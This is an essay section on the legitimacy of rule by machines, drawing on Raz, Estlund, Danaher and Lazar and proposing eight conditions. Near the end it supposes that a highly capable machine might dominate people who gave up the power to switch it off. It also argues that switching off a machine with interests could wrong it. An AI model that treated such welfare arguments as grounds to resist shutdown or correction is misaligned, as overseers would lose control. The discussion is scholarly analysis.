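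## When rule by machines would be legitimate

Even if a machine ran a country's hospitals well and chose sensible laws, citizens could still ask why they should obey it. The American philosopher David Estlund separates two parts of that question, as Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands create duties. Suppose a city's traffic system brakes a car at a junction. Legitimacy concerns whether the city may do that to the driver, while authority concerns whether she would have had a duty to stop if the system had only shown her a red light.

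### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz proposed an influential account of authority as well as of autonomy. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as whether anything could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has to serve the people under it. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that Raz clearly set:

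1. The authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who are to follow them.
2. Those people act on these reasons better by following the directives than by judging for themselves.
3. The matter is not one in which deciding for themselves is more important than deciding correctly.

If all three conditions hold, the directive replaces a person's own judgement. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes every morning. She picks the faster one 70% of the time, and the traffic system picks it 90% of the time. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she takes the same routes she would have taken anyway and is still right 70% of the time. To benefit, she has to follow the system when she disagrees, unless she can tell when she is right, for example because she can see a fallen tree on the system's route.

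Raz meant the reasons people actually have, whether or not they recognise them. A machine could therefore meet the first two conditions while ignoring what people say they want. Pettit would call its power arbitrary, because people could not force it to follow their interests as they see them. The machine would also fall under Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to know a person's real will. Only the third condition protects people here, and the service conception leaves open how much it matters that people decide for themselves.

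Kirby asks whether Raz also needs a fourth condition, that people must reliably believe the authority meets the other three. Without it, people could have a duty to obey an excellent machine that they had every reason to distrust. Under this condition, a machine would have no authority until someone had tested it and the public had good grounds for trusting the tests.

### A traffic system, a medical system and a system that chooses laws

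The traffic system easily meets the conditions. Drivers want to arrive quickly and safely, the system can monitor every junction at once, and hardly any drivers think it important to choose their own lane. But it has authority only over how they get there, not where they go. It would fail the first condition if the city sold priority at junctions to a delivery company, because the other drivers' own reasons don't include the company's profits.

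A medical system can have legitimate authority over some decisions but not others. Ehrenberg, a legal scholar, applies the service conception to directives that require a doctor to act against her own best medical judgement. Such a directive can bind her if following it helps her do what she already has reason to do, mainly to treat her patients well. If a system reads scans more accurately than she does, she may have to accept its reading. But suppose the scan shows a cancer that chemotherapy would slow, giving the patient four more months, most of them in hospital. The system may estimate the odds better than the patient can, but he is entitled to decide whether those months are worth having, even if he decides badly.

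The service conception gives the least help with a system that chooses a country's laws. Some laws, such as those that assign radio frequencies, resemble traffic rules. Others set inheritance taxes or determine what schools teach about religion, and people disagree even about which reasons apply. Until someone settles that disagreement, no one can show that a machine's laws would help everyone act better on their own reasons.

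Critics think Raz leaves out what makes democratic laws binding. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain the nature and source of democratic authority, and Hershovitz makes a similar objection in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. Suppose an elected parliament and a machine would pass the same inheritance tax. Both would fare the same under Raz's first two conditions, but many people would think that only the parliament had a right to pass it. Raz could reply, using his third condition, that it is important for citizens to decide this together. That is a good answer, but the argument then depends mostly on the third condition, and the machine's superior judgement does little to justify its rule.

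In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that, in a democracy or elsewhere, the fact that you would do better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority over you. If a passenger is better at parking than the driver, she has good reason to listen to him, but he has no standing to order her to turn the wheel or to hold her to account if she ignores him. On Darwall's view, a machine's accuracy could make ignoring it unwise, but not wrong.

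### Why being right may not be enough

Estlund makes a related point about political experts. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reconstructs the argument for rule by experts that Estlund set out to defeat:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach the better ones.
2. Some people are better than others at knowing which outcomes these are.
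3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold all or most of the power.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate if power belongs to an elite of people who know best.

Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He argues that people who have to obey a law need a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

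This objection applies to machines too, even though engineers can measure their accuracy. If a system had predicted the effects of 200 past laws much better than any minister, it would be unreasonable to deny that it was good at predicting them. But its record would not show whether a law that raised wages by 2% and closed 50 village schools was good. To score the machine on that, someone would have to decide what a village school is worth, and reasonable people could reject their answer.

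Danaher applies Estlund's argument to what he calls "algocracy", a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Officials may adopt the algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and may still review what they produce. Danaher is concerned that people cannot follow how the algorithms reach their results, even when nothing is hidden, and he sets aside the familiar complaint that companies and governments collect personal data in secret. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that relying on algorithms makes both harder.

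Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. A human storekeeper would keep books together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, so a book may lie beside a kettle. The workers know that this saves space, but nobody can keep track of the shelves or find anything without the software. Danaher fears that the same could happen on a larger scale in government. He argues that a government cannot rightly use force on people who know only a system's general purpose. If a system selects people for tax investigations, they need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

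Danaher judges procedures by both their results and how they treat people. Judging by results alone would allow a court to torture witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts, while judging by treatment alone would allow a respectful procedure that regularly led to disaster. On this mixed view, opacity counts against a system without always condemning it. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* goes further, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to the public. The dispute matters for a harmless but incomprehensible system, such as one that times street lights, because nobody could name a right it had violated.

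### Lazar on what, how and who

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the Australian philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks three questions about any power to govern: what it is for, how the powerful use it, and who has the right to use it. Good aims answer only the first. The second requires limits, rules that people know in advance, and ways to challenge decisions and replace those in charge. The third requires authorisation through a democratic process. Lazar thinks of liberty as negative freedom, including protection from the risk of wrongful interference, and rejects the republican version. So someone who finds Pettit's account of the gentle master unconvincing can still accept Lazar's tests.

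Lazar adds that people must be able to tell whether a power meets the tests. In one example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up litter she did not drop. Even if the stranger is a constable, he cannot prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over her.

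He concludes from this that the powerful have a duty to explain their decisions, mainly to the whole political community, because it authorises them, and only partly to the person a decision affects. If a court rightly convicts a man on secret evidence, he may have no complaint about the verdict, but his fellow citizens still have grounds to object to the court's use of secret evidence. The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether officials are using their power properly.

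This standard requires citizens to know which rules and data a model uses, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, whether the model would have treated a person of another race differently, and which people authorised it, but not what the billions of numbers inside it do. A government could publish most of the required information even about a system whose inner workings no engineer understands. But in his later lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar finds it hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet even basic standards of legitimacy, and he asks on what basis the companies building them think they have democratic permission.

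### The case for accurate machines

Defenders of accurate machines can reply that wrong decisions hurt people more than unexplained ones do. Suppose 50,000 people who are entitled to a benefit apply for it. Human officials wrongly refuse 8% of them, and an opaque system wrongly refuses 2%. The system gets 3,000 more people the money they are owed, and it is hard to justify denying them that money so that others can have an explanation. Human officials also have prejudices. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that some people may dislike automation because human discretion has favoured them. And officials often make up the explanations for their decisions afterwards.

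Lazar answers that this argument would also justify a wise dictator, and that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind one. That will not persuade someone who thinks 3,000 hungry people matter more. His better reply is that people reasonably accept a drug that works for unknown reasons because researchers have tested it in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Often none of these conditions holds for machines that govern. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a system predicts that he would reoffend, for example, nobody can find out whether he would have reoffended. As for human explanations, Lazar points out that an official can show which rules and evidence she used without giving a true account of her private motives.

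To know that the benefit office's system wrongly refused 2%, auditors must have worked out who was entitled by applying rules that people can state. The office could then give those rules to anyone the system refused. It could also let the machine approve claims on its own and send every refusal to an official who has to give reasons. The argument for accuracy is therefore strongest where people can check the results, which is also where accuracy and explanation conflict least. It is weakest for laws, because nobody can check whether a law reflects the right priorities in the way that auditors check a payment.

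### Eight conditions

These arguments and the cases of Robodebt, Amazon and the Gulf states suggest eight conditions that a society run largely by machines might have to meet.

| Condition | Account of freedom that requires it |
|---|---|
| Democratic authorisation | Positive freedom |
| Reasons people can understand | Positive freedom |
| Contestability | Non-domination |
| Power to reverse the delegation | Non-domination |
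| Skills that keep reversal possible | Personal autonomy |
| A livable exit | Non-domination and real freedom |
| A fair share of the gains | Real freedom |
| Machines that serving does not wrong | None, unless machines can be free |

Negative freedom is missing from the table because it concerns how much a ruler interferes, not who rules or how. Someone who cares only about negative freedom would want the conditions to the extent that they made interference less likely.

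### Authorisation, reasons and appeals

The need for democratic authorisation follows from the part of positive freedom that people exercise together. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that people cannot govern themselves collectively if those who hold power lack the authority to use it. A chapter on the *public conception of political authority* distinguishes institutions that act "in our name" from those that act "for us". A machine that discovers what is good for people acts for them, but it acts in their name only if its rules reflect their point of view. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) proposes dividing the authorisation among communities that can each consent, contest or refuse, and giving individuals a right to resist systems that intrude on their conscience.

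Authorisation can conflict with contestability. Suppose a city votes for a traffic system that favours main roads, and a woman on a side street appeals because she waits twenty minutes to get out. If she wins, one person has changed what thousands voted for, but if she has no chance of winning, the appeal is worthless. Democracies usually handle this by letting voters choose the rules and letting courts protect certain interests from those rules, so voters would have to decide in advance which interests a traffic system may never override.

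People need reasons they can understand because they cannot govern themselves by decisions that make no sense to them. Lazar compares two people who make the same good choices, one because a horoscope happens to recommend them and the other because she understands why they are good. He thinks only the second is fully self-determining. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even correct decisions look arbitrary when nobody can justify them, and warns of "governance by no one" when a system has no reasons, no identifiable author and no way to reconsider.

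Giving reasons for decisions can reduce the gains that everyone shares. If a tax office publishes the signs its system uses to detect fraud, fraudsters can avoid them, leaving less money for schools. That may happen less often than officials claim, since Danaher notes that two legal scholars who studied credit scoring found no credible evidence that openness led people to cheat. A tax office could also publish only the general rules and show its full method to an independent auditor, although most citizens would then depend on the auditor.

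Danaher worries about this dependence and considers several ways to keep people involved, including human review, drugs or implants that improve thinking, and personal AI assistants that explain other systems. If only experts can review the algorithms, he argues, rule by algorithm turns into rule by experts. Personal assistants leave people dependent on whoever makes them. He thinks combining review with enhancement is the most promising option, but doubts the enhancements will arrive in time. Lazar's lower standard makes the problem easier, because a citizen can understand and object to a tax office's use of someone's browsing history without understanding the algorithm.

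On Pettit's account, a power is less arbitrary when people can contest its decisions, which Robodebt's victims could do formally but seldom in practice. But appeals can conflict with fair shares. If a patient successfully appeals a system's ranking for kidney transplants, he moves up the list and somebody else moves down. Patients with lawyers or persistent relatives will appeal more often. The hospital can reduce this unfairness by reviewing similar cases whenever one patient wins, so that patients who did not appeal can benefit too.

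### Taking decisions back

A society that can take back what it has delegated to machines has some of the power over them that citizens have over a government they can overthrow. Taking it back is easiest if people plan for it from the start, as the city did when it kept the power to recall its sewer robots. A system that ran the power grid, the banks and the food supply together would be hard to switch off, even if the law allowed it.

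A majority's power to withdraw machines can harm a minority. A paralysed man might rely on machines to lift him, feed him and let him work. If a frightened majority voted to switch off all such machines, the voters would protect themselves from domination, but he would lose most of his real freedom. A constitution could require a human replacement before anyone withdrew a machine that a person needed to live, but this would slow down every withdrawal, including urgent ones.

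The power to reverse rule by machines is of little use if people have forgotten how to do without them. Autonomy in Raz's sense requires mental abilities, and a society needs some of its members to retain practical ones too. Keeping these practical abilities can cause harm. Suppose surgeons in a country perform 100,000 operations of one kind a year, and machines learn to do them with serious complications in 1% of cases, against 3% for human surgeons. To keep 200 surgeons in practice, each doing 50 operations a year, the country must have humans operate on 10,000 patients a year. About 200 more people would then have serious complications each year than if machines did all the operations.

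Simulators would reduce this burden, and so would choosing carefully which skills to keep. The city needs engineers who can tell whether the robots are doing what it wants, and enough people and equipment to run a basic service for a few weeks. Those people don't have to clear sewers by hand as fast as the robots do. But somebody still has to practise in the sewer, and if it is always the same poor people, the gains are not shared fairly. The city could pay them well or share the work out by rota, though a compulsory rota restricts everyone's negative freedom a little.

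Danaher reports that in chess teams of people and computers, the strongest human players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. An organisation that rewards only results will therefore favour people who defer to the machine, and those who might notice it pursuing the wrong aim will gradually leave. To keep their judgement, the organisation has to reward some disagreement that turns out to be mistaken.

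### Exit and fair shares

A livable exit is a way to leave a machine-run arrangement without losing the necessities of life. It matters for real freedom because someone who would starve outside cannot really leave. It also matters for non-domination because a provider has less power over people who can go elsewhere. The exit can be less comfortable than staying. For example, a patient might see a human doctor who is slower and makes more mistakes, and a driver might take a train that no central system controls.

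However, exit can conflict with democratic authorisation. Suppose a city votes for roads on which automatic cars pass a few centimetres apart, and one man insists on driving himself. Letting him drive there would endanger everyone else or force them to give up what they voted for. He can reasonably ask for another way to travel, but not for a place on those roads. Emigration may be the only exit from a system that chooses laws, which is another reason to hold it to a higher standard than a traffic system.

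A fair share of the gains gives people the means to use their free time. It also makes exit possible, if they keep the money when they leave. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are wary of relying on a basic income because it might leave people secure but without purpose. They suggest using the gains from AI to guarantee socially valuable jobs, for example in mental health support, teaching or restoring the environment. Such jobs would supply the latent benefits that Jahoda described. But people who can get their share only by taking a job the state offers have a weaker exit than people with an unconditional income, and an official who assigns the jobs has power over them. O'Neill and colleagues also list a basic income among their policies, and combining it with guaranteed jobs would avoid most of this problem, since people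 could refuse a job they disliked.

A fair share includes good work as well as money. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations using estimates of exposure to automation from 2013 and 2023. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be the less satisfying ones, as Wilde would have hoped. That relationship weakens or even reverses in the 2023 estimates, which account for generative AI, and the exposed jobs include teaching and therapy. Machines may never take over these jobs, and the same is true of the exposed tasks that Ranjit and others asked workers about. But people who want to keep these jobs may have to insist on keeping them.

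### Whether serving wrongs the machines

All the conditions so far protect people. Wilde's plan to enslave machines is innocent only if the machines have no interests. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended a similar plan in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), arguing that robots are objects people own, and that people are responsible for them because people design their goals and behaviour. She argued that treating robots as persons would waste care that humans need and let manufacturers blame their products. She concluded that people should not build robots to which they would owe anything.

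Other researchers doubt that builders can be so sure of what they have built. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or be agents in a morally important sense. They did not claim that any system already was, but thought companies should start assessing their systems and preparing for the possibility. Like Bryson, they think it matters whether a machine has interests, and she can answer that the uncertainty is a reason to stop before building one that does. But companies that do not know how to recognise a machine with interests cannot be certain they are following her advice.

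Designers might try to solve the problem by making machines that want to serve, since a machine that loved cleaning sewers would not suffer from it. But under Dworkin's test, it matters how a desire arose, and the designers would have given the machine that desire because it suited them. A defender could reply that nobody chooses their first desires, and that parents also try to shape what their children want. But parents usually hope that their children will grow up to question those desires, while a manufacturer of willing servants would regard such questioning as a fault.

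If machines did have interests, protecting them would conflict with keeping the power to reverse the delegation. Switching off a sewer robot that can be wronged might resemble killing a servant because the household no longer needs him. On Pettit's account, a machine that is an agent and that people can switch off at will is itself dominated. But if people gave up that power, a sufficiently capable machine could dominate them. Laws can protect human beings from one another partly because no one person is much stronger than all the rest. Nobody knows whether laws could do the same between people and far more capable machines, so even those who reject Bryson's view of today's robots have some reason to follow her advice.

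### Tools, agents and developers' principles

One proposal would avoid several of these conflicts. O'Neill and colleagues want society to favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over "agentic AI", autonomous systems that make decisions for people. They draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who contrasted tools that their users control with industrial ones that make people dependent. They also support a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting to change it. People could more easily stop relying on such tools, and a tool with no aims of its own is less likely to be something people could wrong.

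The distinction between tools and agents is useful, but it does not determine who makes the decisions. A sewer robot that plans its own route and works all night unsupervised is an agent in the engineers' sense, but the city has delegated only a task to it. If ministers always pass whichever law a scientist AI predicts will do best, they have delegated the decision to it, even though it only makes predictions, which makes it a tool. The European court reasoned similarly about the German credit score that a bank relied on. Keeping machines as tools therefore requires people who sometimes reject their results. Companies also have strong reasons to sell agents, because an agent saves the customer more work.

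O'Neill and colleagues accept that companies competing for profit will not make this change by themselves. They propose treating AI as a commons, a resource that many bodies govern together, and turning the leading AI companies into collectively owned non-profits. They also suggest an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. An international body could stop companies racing one another, but ordinary voters would have less influence over it than over their own government and could not easily leave its jurisdiction. This is presumably one reason for spreading control among many bodies.

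Developers have published principles about human control of AI. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may disagree and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape monitoring. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks the company's rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and ranks the businesses' instructions above those from individual users. It also says models should not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

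If the models follow these documents, someone will be able to correct them or switch them off, which matters for every condition that depends on reversal. But that control would belong mainly to the company. A citizen whose government uses Claude to assess benefits would gain nothing from it unless she had some control over the company or the government. Lazar called Anthropic's publication of an earlier constitution a step forward because people could at least see the rules, but he noted that they still couldn't see how the model applied them.

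*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that a private company's constitution lacks legitimacy for this kind of use, and proposes that the public help write one and that special AI courts interpret it. Anthropic had tried a small version of the first idea in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans suggest and vote on rules for a model. The exercise showed that a company can train a model on principles the public has helped choose. It was not democratic authorisation, because the company ran the experiment and could ignore the result.
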